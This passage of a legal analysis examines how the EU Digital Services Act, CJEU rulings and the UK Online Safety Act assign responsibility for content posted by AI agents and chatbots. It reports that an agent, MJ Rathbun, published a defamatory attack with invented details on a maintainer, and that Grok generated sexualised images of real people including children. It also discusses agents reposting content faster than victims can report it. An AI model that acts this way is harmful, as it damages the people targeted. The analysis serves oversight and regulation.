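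That warning concerns the deployer's liability, which courts should treat separately from the host's exemption. A deployer can provide a post without being at fault for it. If the deployer's fault determined whether GitHub was exempt, the exemption would depend on private instructions that GitHub cannot see.

A deployer who can't be identified is still a person, so 1F916 could keep the exemption for a post signed only with a key. Under the DSA's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, a service does not count as facilitating illegal activity merely because it makes users impossible to identify. Moltbook could also keep the exemption for a post by an intruder who used one of its exposed tokens, since the intruder would also be a person using the service.

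The platform would lose the exemption only if a court found that no person had requested the storage. The victim could then sue the platform under national law, even if the platform was blameless. European courts have the same reason as American ones to avoid this result.

But having a deployer to hold responsible helps the victim little if nobody knows who the deployer is. A court can order a platform to identify a user, but under Article 10 the order can only require information that the platform has already collected, which for 1F916 might be only a key.

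### Knowledge, control and voluntary checks

Under Article 6 of the DSA, in the Council of the European Union's text, the exemption applies while the company has no "actual knowledge" of the illegal content. In a claim for damages, the company can also lose the exemption if it was aware of facts that made the illegality "apparent". A company that acquires either kind of knowledge keeps the exemption if it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it, but the article sets no deadline in hours.

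The knowledge must be specific. Moltbook would not lose the exemption just because its managers know in general that some agents post scams. The exemption does not prevent injunctions, so a court can still order a company that meets every condition to remove a post.

Article 6 also withdraws the exemption where the recipient acts under the company's "authority or control". The recitals, which Hannes Snellman also reproduces, give the example of a marketplace that sets its traders' prices. If Moltbook's instruction file only tells agents to read and post every few hours, Moltbook controls when they act but not what they write. An instruction to write about a particular person would look much more like setting a trader's prices. Before withdrawing the exemption, a court would also have to treat the agent's obedience as the deployer's, even though the deployer may never have read the file.

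Under Article 7, a company does not lose the exemption solely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, as long as it does so diligently and in good faith. If the company uses automated tools, the recitals call for reasonable steps to keep their error rate low. Article 7 addresses the same problem that led Congress to enact Section 230.

Article 8 prohibits any general requirement that these companies monitor what they store or search for signs of illegal activity. No EU country could therefore use a general law to make a hosting company check every agent's post for defamation. Authorities can still require these companies to act against specific content.

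### When a host stops being neutral

The Court has long held that only a neutral host can use the exemption, which excludes a company that plays an "active role" giving it knowledge of, or control over, the content. In *L'Oréal v eBay* (2011), the cosmetics company sued over infringing goods that sellers had listed on eBay. The Court held that storing listings for a fee did not make eBay active, but that eBay lost the exemption for listings it had promoted or whose presentation it had helped to optimise.

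In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), rights holders sued over unlawful uploads to a video platform and a file-sharing service. Although YouTube ranked and recommended videos, the Court assumed that it could generally use the exemption. It also held that using software to detect unlawful videos did not give YouTube an active role. The DSA's recitals include the part of this ruling under which recommending content to match a user's profile does not by itself give a company "specific" knowledge of anything illegal.

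On 16 June 2026, in *WebGroup and Coyote*, the Court gave "control" a much wider meaning. Coyote System runs a driving app whose users report roadside police checks, and France bars such services from passing on some of those reports. The Court held that knowledge and control are separate tests, and that a company that meets either one is not a host.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the case, *Information society services* (2026), a company has control if its algorithm determines "under what conditions, how and in which order of priority" information is rebroadcast, even if the process is automatic and no employee ever sees the information. Merely categorising and indexing content does not count as control. A company with such control also loses the benefit of the ban on general monitoring, according to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026*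 (2026).

Almost every social platform has an algorithm that decides what people see first. Church concludes that the Court has "largely swept away" the exemption, and that any automatic recommendation or moderation system may be enough to lose it. De Bandt's *Joined cases WebGroup (C-188/24) and Coyote (C-190/24)* reads the ruling more narrowly, so that a platform loses the exemption only when its algorithm determines how information spreads in the interest of the company or its service. The judgment includes this condition, although the press release omits it. But it is not much of a limit, because a company can nearly always be said to rank posts in the interest of its service.

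The facts are a better reason for caution. Coyote's algorithm combined drivers' reports, filtered out unconfirmed ones and generated traffic information from the rest. Advocate General Szpunar, who advised the Court, considered the result a new body of information. A feed that puts unaltered posts in order does less. The Court also left it to the French court to decide whether Coyote had control.

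EFF objects that the ruling is hard to reconcile with the DSA, which regulates recommendation systems in detail but keeps the hosting exemption for platforms that use them. The DSA's definitions strengthen this objection because they treat an online platform as a kind of hosting service. If ranking posts meant that a company was no longer a host, the largest social networks could argue that the duties written for them, including the risk assessments in Articles 34 and 35, did not apply, and the legislators cannot have wanted that.

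The Court has yet to apply its new test to the DSA. Church thinks the DSA's additional duties might lead the Court to rule differently, but he notes that the recitals still refer to knowledge "or" control. EFF doubts that the outcome would have changed under the DSA. The arguments for the narrower reading are stronger, but a platform would be unwise to rely on it.

A second ruling, *AGCOM v Google*, followed on 16 July. Italy's communications regulator had fined Google €750,000 over YouTube videos promoting online gambling, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Multimedia platforms* (2026). The videos' creator belonged to YouTube's partner programme, which shares advertising revenue with creators. Before admitting a creator, Google reviewed the channel's main theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and their titles and descriptions.

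The Court held that a company which conducts such a review learns the "essential content" of the channel and is no longer neutral towards it. The judgment, reproduced in kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), distinguishes this from discovering an illegal video by chance or through a complaint, when the company is still a host and can protect itself by removing the video. After a partnership review, removal no longer protects it. EFF criticises the Court for inferring too quickly that a company which checks a channel's eligibility knows about its illegal content. The criticism is strongest for channels where unlawful videos are the exception. Gambling was the main theme of the channels in this case, and the Italian court still has to verify that Google could not reasonably have missed it.

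Moltbook is much more exposed to these rulings than GitHub, which shows the comments on a pull request in chronological order and serves each user's blog at its own address. Even if agents' votes determine which posts appear first, Moltbook chose the algorithm that turns votes into a ranking, and on Church's reading that could be control. If Moltbook started paying popular agents' deployers after reviewing their posts, *AGCOM* would put the exemption for those agents' posts in doubt even if the ranking did not.

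### Posts about named people after *Russmedia*

Data-protection law can make a platform liable even when it has done everything the hosting exemption requires. In *Russmedia*, which the Court decided on 2 December 2025, an unknown person had placed an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The company removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it.

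The Court held that the marketplace and the advertiser were joint "controllers" of the woman's data. A controller decides why and how to process personal data and has duties under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The marketplace published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, and its terms of use let it reuse them.

As a controller, the company had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as details of someone's health or sex life, before publishing them. It then had to check whether the advertiser was the person described and, if not, refuse the advertisement unless that person had explicitly consented or another exception applied. It also had to take security measures against copying. The company could not rely on the hosting exemption or the ban on general monitoring to avoid these duties.

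In *CJEU Russmedia decision expands platform controller duties under GDPR*, Radlanski finds no fundamentally new principles in the judgment. EFF complains that the Court preferred preventive control of content and paid little attention to how checking what everyone writes harms privacy. They can both be right, because a long-standing definition of "controller" has very different consequences for a service that publishes thousands of posts an hour. Church notes that it is unclear whether the duties extend beyond advertisements to user content in general.

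If they do, agent platforms will find them unusually hard to meet. An agent is never the person whose data it posts, so the platform would have to check who deployed it. When an agent mentions its owner's illness, Moltbook could perhaps compare the name in the post with the account that posted the verification tweet, although that account may not show a real name. If the post concerns someone else's illness, Moltbook would need evidence of consent or another exception. 1F916 has no identity to check, so it would have to refuse both posts. Either platform would also need software that recognises sensitive data before a post appears.

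The attack on Shambaugh might have passed even this check, because he does not describe any of the personal information in it as concerning his health, sex life or another sensitive category. The GDPR's ordinary rules, including the duty to keep personal data accurate, could still apply to the invented details. *Russmedia* would help most with the leaks and sexual smears that are hardest to undo.

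### A notice about the MJ Rathbun post

If Shambaugh lived in an EU country, he could complain to GitHub under Article 16, which requires every hosting company to provide an easy electronic way to report illegal content. GitHub's form would have to let him explain why the content is illegal, give its exact address, provide his name and email address, and state that he believes in good faith that his complaint is accurate. He should give the addresses of both the blog post and the comment linking to it, because a notice gives the host knowledge only of the specific item it identifies.

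The explanation matters most, because a notice gives GitHub knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". If Shambaugh objected that the agent called him insecure, his notice would fail, since the law of many countries protects such opinions. He would do better to choose an invented detail that the post presents as fact, explain why it damages his reputation, and attach evidence that it is false. Even then, GitHub might reasonably doubt whether the statement is defamatory under the relevant national law. The procedure works poorly for defamation because a reader usually can't tell from an accusation alone whether it is false.

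GitHub would have to confirm receipt, then tell Shambaugh without undue delay what it had decided and how he could challenge the decision. The decision must be timely, diligent and objective, and GitHub must disclose any automation it used to reach it, according to the online guide *Article 16*. If the notice made clear that the post was illegal and GitHub did nothing, GitHub would lose the exemption for that post and Shambaugh could sue it under national law.

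If GitHub removed the post, Article 17 would require it to send the user its reasons. In MJ Rathbun's case, those reasons would probably go to an inbox that the agent reads. Given how the deployer handled comments, the agent might well write any appeal too.

Both sides can appeal if the service is an online platform. Article 20 gives them at least six months to complain to the company for free, and the company may not decide the complaint by automated means alone. Under Article 21, they can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. They can go to court at any time. These appeal rights clearly fit GitHub's public comment threads but fit the blog less well, because ordinary web hosting does not count as an online platform when spreading information to the public is only a minor feature. Small companies, probably including Moltbook when it launched, are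 exempt from both articles.

### Copies made in seconds, and posts that software has flagged

An agent can defeat this procedure by posting new versions faster than the victim can report them. If it publishes one every ten seconds, it produces 360 in an hour, each at its own address. Notices work against a person who has to write each post because repetition takes that person time, but an agent can repeat a post in almost no time.

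A court order goes further than a notice. The Court of Justice has allowed national courts to order a host to remove content identical or similar to content already declared illegal, and does not regard this as general monitoring. In *Coyote* it applied similar reasoning to roadside checks, because software could block the prohibited information without the company having to read drivers' messages. Software can block exact copies of the attack on Shambaugh in the same way. But if an agent rewrites the accusation each time and adds new details, somebody has to judge whether each version is still unlawful.

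Suspending an account is more effective than removing its posts one by one. Article 23 requires online platforms to warn and then suspend recipients who frequently provide "manifestly" illegal content. Since the recipient is the deployer, not the agent, the suspension should cover every agent that the same person runs. To enforce this, a platform has to know which accounts belong to the same person, and 1F916 does not. Agents could also flood a platform with false notices, and Article 23 provides for the platform to stop processing notices from a person who frequently submits unfounded ones.

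Many platforms would detect the copies with moderation software. Under Article 7, using the software does not by itself forfeit the exemption, but a flag on a particular post may still give the company knowledge of that post, because under the recitals a company can acquire knowledge through its own investigations. In *AGCOM* the Court treated an examination as a source of knowledge "whether automated or carried out by natural persons".

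In the *AGCOM* partnership review, however, Google chose to examine particular channels and made a business decision based on what it found, whereas an ordinary filter scores every post and is often wrong. No court has yet decided when such a score amounts to knowledge. The answer should depend on what the software's result establishes. If the software matches a post to text that a court has already declared illegal, the illegality is apparent. If it gives a post a 60% chance of being defamatory, that does not establish that the accusation is false, and the company has little more than a suspicion.

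If the company acts on the flag, for example by hiding a post from its front page because of a high score, it can't easily claim later that it was unaware of the problem. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026) warn in *The hosting defence* that what a partnership review team learns effectively becomes the platform's knowledge and should go promptly to the staff who can remove content. The same advice makes sense for an automated queue. In *Bouck*, Judge Seeborg was also unpersuaded when Meta relied on automated review to deny knowledge, though he was applying a different legal test.

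### Services that generate the text themselves

All of this assumes that the text comes from outside the platform. Scholars disagree about whether a service is still a host when the company's own model writes the text. Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo set out the dispute in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026). They cite Edwards and colleagues for the main objection: the hosting exemption covers information that the user provides, and the user provides only the prompt. If producing the answer counts as creating content, the company is a content provider and cannot claim the exemption.

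Other scholars would classify chatbots as search engines under the DSA. Botero Arcila argues that the definition of a search engine does not depend on the format of the results, so a written answer can qualify as well as a list of links. Lorente and Gardhouse consider ChatGPT a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform, but they concede that it does not spread users' prompts to the public, as a platform must. These arguments are stronger as a case for regulating chatbots than for exempting their providers from liability. Even a recognised search engine is exempt only if its activity fits one of the DSA's protected categories. The classification also leaves open who is liable for the generated text, a question that a Munich court faced over Google's AI Overviews.

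Bassini and Palumbo accept that the DSA fits generative AI poorly but favour applying it anyway. Companies that offer generative AI would take on duties to assess risks and handle notices, and in return they would get the hosting exemption for their models' output. They argue that strict liability would be too harsh for the output of a "black box". The duties are attractive because they would cover standalone chatbots as well as those built into a large platform. The exemption is harder to justify, since a host has it because it did not choose the words, whereas a model's developer trains the system that produces them and can change it. Notices also work badly for a private chat, where the victim may never see the false statement and the model can generate it again for the next person who asks.

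As the law is now written, X has little chance of using the exemption for a false accusation that Grok writes and posts, because the recitals exclude information that comes from the company itself. Character.AI could claim the exemption for a character description that a user wrote, but would struggle to claim it for the character's replies. Moltbook and GitHub can largely avoid disputes over whether the content is their own, because agents write their posts elsewhere and submit them as finished text.

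## United Kingdom: a statute that treats some bots as users

Section 55 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* explicitly covers bots and treats some of them as users of the services they post on. This makes British law clearer than American or EU law, under which courts would have to fit agents into definitions written for people.

The Act requires companies to take certain precautions in running their services, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces those duties. Section 230 and the hosting exemption, by contrast, help to decide whether a victim can hold a platform company liable. Woodhouse (2026), in *The Online Safety Act*, puts full implementation at mid-2027.

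### How an agent's post becomes user content

Most duties on social platforms concern "user-generated content", meaning content that a user generates, uploads or shares on the service and that another user may encounter there. Section 55 adds two rules about software.

Under the Online Safety Act, content still counts as the user's if it comes from "software or an automated tool applied by the user". A bot is itself a user if its functions include interacting with user-generated content and it is not "controlled by or on behalf of the provider of the service", meaning the platform company. Bird & Bird's *Does the UK Online Safety Act regulate AI?* notes that the Act doesn't define "bot" beyond providing that "automated tool" includes one. An agent that reads a thread and replies to it fits either term.

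The definition excludes some content no matter who sends it, including emails, text messages and live one-to-one voice calls. If an agent harasses somebody by email, this part of the Act therefore imposes no duties, though it might if the agent posted the same words on a forum.

Outside agents (arrangement A) are the easy case. Moltbook's agents read and answer one another's posts, and their deployers, not Moltbook, started them, so their posts qualify under both rules. If Moltbook used its instruction file to dictate what agents write, it might control them, and they would then no longer be users under the bot rule. Their posts would probably still qualify under the tool rule, because the deployers applied the software.

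Under the UK statute, MJ Rathbun's comment on GitHub was user content whichever of Shambaugh's three explanations of the attack is correct. The statute does not require anyone to find a legal person behind the comment, unlike the American definition of a content provider and the EU definition of a recipient. It also makes no difference that matplotlib's maintainers did not want the agent there.

Reed and colleagues are less sure that the Act works for agents. In their example, a company tells an agent to promote its business and lets it decide what to post. The agent then prompts the platform's own AI to write something, and they ask whether "a user" generated the result. Under section 55, the answer is probably yes, because the agent is a user under the bot rule and the platform's AI is a tool that this user applied. This is a literal reading that no court has tested.

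Their doubt is stronger for section 3, which decides whether a site is a regulated "user-to-user service". That section also refers to content from one user that another may encounter, but the bot rule is written only for interpreting section 55. The operator of a forum closed to humans could argue that the forum has no users in section 3's sense. Moltbook's operator could not easily argue this, because people register the agents and read what they post.

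Agents don't count toward a foreign site's link to the UK either. The Act's *Part 12 Interpretation and final provisions* defines a "United Kingdom user" in terms of individuals and entities, and an agent is neither. Agents running on British computers would therefore not add to the number of UK users unless their deployers were counted. But the Act can also cover a service that people in the UK can use if it poses a material risk of significant harm to them. A small forum like 1F916 might meet that test.

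### What the platform company has to do

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the main duties. A platform company must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on its service. It must take proportionate measures to prevent them from encountering "priority" illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. If such content appears, the company must minimise how long it stays up and remove it swiftly after learning of it. If children are likely to use the service, the company must also carry out a second risk assessment and take measures against content harmful to children, including effective age checks for pornography. Users must have an easy way to report content and complain.

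For Moltbook, a serious risk assessment would have to cover unlimited sign-ups and the speed at which one deployer's agents can repeat a post. The duties are about precautions, so a single illegal post does not prove a breach. They still require more initiative than the hosting exemption does, because a company cannot simply wait for notices. Ofcom's first-year review, cited by Reed and colleagues, found that many providers left out important information about governance and did not clearly identify who was responsible for the risk assessment.

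"Illegal" here means criminal. Defamation is a civil wrong in the UK, so GitHub would have no duty under the Act to remove the attack on Shambaugh merely because it was defamatory. The attack would have to amount to an offence, such as knowingly sending a false message with intent to cause non-trivial psychological harm.

Such an offence depends on somebody's state of mind, and an agent has none that the criminal law recognises. Under section 192 of the Act, companies must instead consider the mind of the person who may be assumed to control the bot, or of the actual controller if they know who that is. This works when a deployer orders an attack. If the deployer never read the post, as MJ Rathbun's deployer claimed, nobody both knew it was false and meant it to cause harm. A post that would be illegal content if a human wrote it might then be lawful because the agent's deployer hadn't read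 it.

A speaker in the House of Lords raised this problem on 18 March 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The speaker said that a bot "does not intend harm, but it can be designed to cause it", and asked ministers to drop the requirement to prove human intent for AI-generated content. Dropping it for every offence would be too broad, because for some offences only intent distinguishes a crime from a mistake. The problem hardly arises for child sexual abuse images, because Ofcom's guidance, which Bird & Bird quote, treats an indecent image of a child as illegal content even when generative AI made it.

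### Fines for the company, but no damages for the victim

Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service, or to make internet providers block it.

The Act does not let victims claim damages when a company breaches these duties, and British courts are slow to infer such a right where Parliament has given enforcement to a regulator. Someone in Shambaugh's position would have to rely on ordinary law. In England and Wales, section 5 of the Defamation Act 2013 gives a website's operator a defence to a defamation claim if it did not post the statement. The operator can lose that defence if the victim cannot identify who posted the statement, sends a proper notice of complaint and gets no adequate response. A platform is therefore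 easier to sue when the deployer cannot be traced, but only if the platform mishandles the complaint.

### Grok on X and Grok on its own

Section 55 makes a less obvious distinction among agents that the platform company runs itself (arrangement C). Under the bot rule, Grok cannot be a user of X if X, or somebody acting on X's behalf, controls it. Ofcom treats X's operator and xAI, the provider of the standalone Grok service, as separate companies, so X could conceivably argue that xAI controls Grok for xAI's own purposes. That argument would be self-defeating, because it would make Grok a user and its posts regulated content.

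The tool rule covers much of what Grok does on X anyway. When a user asks Grok to alter a photograph and the result appears in a public thread, the user has arguably applied a tool to generate content. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI* stresses that this rule depends on who applies the tool, not who controls it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* treats AI-generated content that users share on a service like X the same as human-made content.

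If Grok wrote a post without any prompt, the post would be X's own content and outside these duties, because no user applied the tool and the bot is not a user. The replies might be outside them too, because section 55 exempts comments on content that the provider publishes. That exemption suits readers' comments under a newspaper article, but on a social network it would let a company shrink its duties by having its own agent start the conversations.

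Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026, after reports that people were using Grok to make and share sexualised images of real people, including children. On 3 February, Ofcom (2026) explained why it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images. The Act does not cover a chatbot that lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography. When the Act does cover a chatbot, images it makes without searching the internet are generally covered only if they are pornographic or users can share them with one another. Services that generate pornography must check users' ages, and Ofcom was still considering whether to investigate xAI over those checks.

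The X investigation is still open after eleven months. On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed it to the duties about illegal content. Ofcom had found that accounts without a verified adult age could sometimes reach pornography on X, a fault that was not directly related to the reports about Grok and that X had fixed. It made no findings on the duties to protect children. Ofcom has not announced a provisional decision against X, which would have to come before any fine. The case may show what precautions Ofcom expects of a platform that offers users a powerful image generator.

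### Who controls a persona

Section 55 is least clear about arrangement B, in which a user designs a persona and the platform's model runs it. Suppose Alice writes and publishes a character on Character.AI, and in a private chat the character encourages Ben to hurt himself. The company's model generated the words in response to what Ben typed.

Under the tool rule, the result depends on whether Alice or Ben applied the tool. If Alice did, the words are her content and Ben is another user who encountered them, so Character.AI's duties cover the chat. If Ben did, the words are his content and no other user has encountered them, so they are unregulated unless he shares them.

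Ofcom favours the first answer. In an open letter of November 2024, it said that when users create chatbots and make them available to others, whatever those chatbots produce is user-generated content. In a statement of February 2026, it said that one-to-one exchanges with a chatbot fall outside the main duties if they involve no searching or sharing. The two positions are compatible if publishing a chatbot counts as sharing what it later writes, but the Act does not clearly provide for that.

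The bot rule leads to a dispute about who controls the bot. The power to block or delete it cannot be enough by itself, because every platform has that power over every account, and no bot would then count as a user. Control has to mean something closer to deciding what the bot does. Character.AI seems to have control in the ordinary sense, since it chooses and trains the model and can filter every line, but Alice also decides part of what the bot does.

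Another provision of the Act, section 226(15), gives Alice's side some support. It treats anyone who makes an automated tool available on a service as having control over the content the tool generates. Parliament limited that rule to two subsections on who counts as a service's provider, and did not repeat it in section 55. A court could infer that supplying the tool does not amount to control of the bot under section 55. The inference is reasonable but not compelling, because section 55 concerns control over the bot rather than over the content it generates.

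Published personas are probably within the Act, mainly because of the tool rule. But if Character.AI's own staff had written the same character, no user would have designed it, and Ben's chat could fall outside the duties even though the company had more influence over what he read. The Online Safety Act can therefore impose the fewest duties on content that a company makes itself, which is the content that exposes it to the most liability under Section 230 and the hosting exemption.

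### The 2026 legislation

Ministers promised in February 2026 to make all chatbot providers meet the duties on illegal content. On 18 March the House of Lords went further and approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) explains that the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act.

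The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April. Law firms have described its effect on chatbots differently. Wiggin reports that the Act creates an offence of supplying a chatbot that produces prohibited content. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists offences for tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images, but none for chatbots in general. It also describes a new duty on platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a report, which would apply to posts by agents as well as people.

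For chatbots, the central change is a new section 216A of the Online Safety Act, which lets the Secretary of State make regulations extending the Act to "AI services", meaning internet services that can produce AI-generated content. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) explains that the regulations may copy or adapt existing duties, exempt some services and set thresholds. Both Houses must approve the regulations, which may address only illegal AI-generated content and the use of AI services for priority offences. They could not, therefore, extend the duties about content that is lawful but harmful to children. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026 separately lets ministers restrict children's access to online services and features.

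No duties under section 216A exist yet. On 8 December the government opened a consultation on how to use the power. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to put regulations before Parliament later that year. DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026) confirms that the consultation covers "tools that act on a user's behalf", which describes agents well.

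Regulations of this kind could make the dispute over Alice's persona much less important. Character.AI would have duties about illegal content because its service generates text, regardless of who controlled the character. Standalone Grok would have the same duties for the same reason. A model provider that runs an agent's model on its own servers could also meet the definition. An agent framework such as OpenClaw fits less well because a program on somebody's own computer is not obviously an internet service. If the model runs there too, there may be no provider for Ofcom to regulate.

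## The Digital Services Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk

Like the UK, the EU makes platform companies take precautions before anyone complains, but it reserves the most demanding duties for very large services. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the companies that run these services to look for "systemic" risks at least once a year and reduce the ones they find. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces both articles. It can fine a company for breaking them even if the hosting exemption protects the company from liability for every post.

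### Counting people and not agents

The duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million "average monthly active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of the population. A search engine's operator must publish its count at least every six months, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, and platform companies must do the same. When a service reaches the threshold, the Commission designates it as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company.

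The Commission doesn't have to accept the company's figure and can use other information, as long as it gives the company ten working days to respond. It ends the designation once the service has stayed below 45 million monthly users in the EU for a full year.

Under Recital 77, in the text from the Council of the European Union, people count as active users if they see or supply information on the service at least once in the period. Somebody who only reads Moltbook therefore counts, even though humans aren't supposed to post there. The company should count each person only once where possible, but it doesn't have to track individuals to do so. It may also "discount automated users such as bots or scrapers" if it can do this without extra tracking.

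Recital 77 uses the word "may", so it permits a company to leave agents out of its user count but does not by itself require this. A stronger reason to leave them out is that a recipient must be a person or a company, so when an agent posts, the recipient is its deployer.

Suppose an agent platform has 60 million agents in the EU, run by 5 million people, and another 10 million people visit it to read. Counting the agents and the readers gives 70 million, far above the threshold. Counting only people gives at most 15 million, a third of the threshold, and fewer if some deployers' agents did nothing that month. The Commission would have no basis for designating this platform, however much its agents posted.

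The company might struggle to prove the lower number. Moltbook could not tell an agent from a person with a script, and 1F916 cannot tell which agents share a deployer. A company in that position might have to report a figure it knows is too high. Ordinary services also face disputes about how to count users. The retailer Zalando, which has challenged its designation in court, reports 74.5 million monthly users for its retail business but 26.8 million for third-party content, according to the European Commission's list of designated services (2026).

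Moltbook is far below the threshold, and Meta's ownership does not change that, because companies count each service's users separately. But if Meta moved Moltbook's agents into Facebook or Instagram, which each have a reported 259 million monthly users in the EU, Articles 34 and 35 would cover them immediately. GitHub is not on the Commission's list, so it had no duty under these articles to anticipate attacks like the one on Shambaugh.

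The threshold depends on how many people use a service, which is a poor measure of how many people its agents can harm. If agents planned a fraud on a small forum and then emailed 50 million people, those people would not count toward the threshold. The Commission can issue further rules to refine the counting method, and the DSA requires it to take account of technological developments. But it could hardly count agents this way, because such rules cannot change the DSA's definition of a recipient.

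### From assessment to fine

A designated company has to assess the risks that arise from the design of its service, from "related systems" and from the way people use the service. It must do this every year, and also before it deploys any function likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. Article 34 puts the risks into four groups:

- the spread of illegal content through the service
- effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy, data protection, free expression and the rights of the child
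- effects on civic debate, elections and public security
- effects on gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being

For the last three groups, the company has to consider foreseeable effects as well as actual ones. It must weigh how severe and how probable each risk is. The recitals suggest considering how many people a problem could affect, whether the damage would be reversible and how hard it would be to reverse.

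The assessment must also cover "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service", and the recitals mention fake accounts and bots. The legislators therefore considered automated accounts, but as a way to manipulate a service built for people. On an agent platform, automated accounts are the normal users, so a company has to distinguish harmful automation from the automation it invites.

Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks the company has found. Its examples include changing the service's design or terms, handling notices faster, adjusting the recommender system and strengthening internal testing. The company chooses among them and must consider how they affect fundamental rights, especially free expression. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or public health, the Commission can order a company to act for up to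 three months, but the company chooses the specific measures.

Every year the company must pay an independent auditor to check whether the company has met its obligations. The company has to give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions about its algorithms. The auditor gives a positive or negative opinion, must explain anything it could not examine, and may recommend changes. The company then has to report what it did about those recommendations.

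Article 40 adds a check by outside researchers. Those who pass a vetting process can request internal data to study systemic risks, and a wider group, including non-profit organisations, can access data that is already public. A researcher could use this access to measure how often hundreds of accounts post the same accusation on the same day. Vetted access has started slowly in Germany, where the regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025 and applicants had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land (2026).

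The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Hajdari reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that fines under the DSA total about €870 million. The largest was €550 million, against the marketplace AliExpress in July 2026.

In May 2026, the Commission fined another marketplace, Temu, €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. This case is more instructive because it shows that a platform can be fined for a poor risk assessment alone. The fine came about two years after Temu's designation and 19 months after the Commission opened proceedings. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such a case.

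### ChatGPT's designation

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA). It was the first AI chatbot to be designated as either a very large online search engine or a very large online platform. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it answers prompts "including by searching the web". ChatGPT's web search fits the DSA's definition of a search engine, which requires that people can search, in principle, all websites.

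OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU for the six months to March 2026, but counted only people who used ChatGPT's search function. Commentators therefore disagree about what the Commission designated. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will now apply to the search function, while Search Engine Journal reads the decision as covering ChatGPT itself.

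The Commission's announcement supports the broader reading because it names ChatGPT as the designated service and makes no exception for conversations without a search. Vermeulen and Lemoine agree that the decision does not appear to separate the functions. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging, a precedent OpenAI could use to argue for a narrower scope. Even if OpenAI succeeded, the chat function might still be a "related system" whose risks it has to assess, so the disagreement matters less for Article 34.

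OpenAI's search service clearly exceeds the user threshold. The company's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page gives a newer figure of 185.6 million search users for the six months to 30 September.

The extra duties do not yet apply to OpenAI, because the Commission's announcement gives the deadline for compliance as "by January 2027". That date fits the four-month period in Article 33, but Hajdari gives the end of November and PPC Land the end of December.

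This designation has limited reach over harm done through agent platforms. Someone who runs an agent on OpenClaw usually connects it to a model through the provider's paid programming interface, without using ChatGPT. The Commission's announcement does not mention that interface, and it is unclear whether it is a "related system" of ChatGPT.

An agent that runs inside ChatGPT is a clearer case, because its actions are a use of the designated service. But if the agent posts something illegal on a forum, the forum rather than ChatGPT spreads it, so the post fits badly into the first group of risks. OpenAI would have to consider it under another group, such as effects on privacy or mental well-being.

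The requirement to assess critical functions before release could affect OpenAI more. According to Slaughter and May (2026), AI products change so often that they may need these assessments more frequently than older platforms do, and companies have little guidance on them. Not every model update is critical, but letting ChatGPT log in to websites and post for its users would probably count, because it would turn a service that answers questions into one that can take actions that affect other people.

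### The Grok images and the case against X

When a social network adds its own agent, the agent's users need not be counted separately. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion on ChatGPT would have been different if a social network had integrated it, as X did with Grok. X, which has 115.1 million monthly users in the EU, has been a designated platform since 2023, so what Grok does there is part of X's risk profile.

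In late 2025 and early 2026, X users found that they could use a short prompt to make Grok edit photographs of real people, including children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok generated, and X spread, at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle also cites reports that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

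None of the three annual risk assessments X had published mentioned Grok as a possible risk. In one, X called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a "low risk item" because it considered the risk under control. Vergnolle found that X's work on protecting minors mostly concerned users' ages and children's access to the site. That approach would not cover a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else uploads.

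Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system. Article 34 covers both. X could argue that Grok belongs outside its assessment because xAI, its sister company, makes it, but Vergnolle's conclusion is more persuasive, since Grok was replying publicly under X users' posts.

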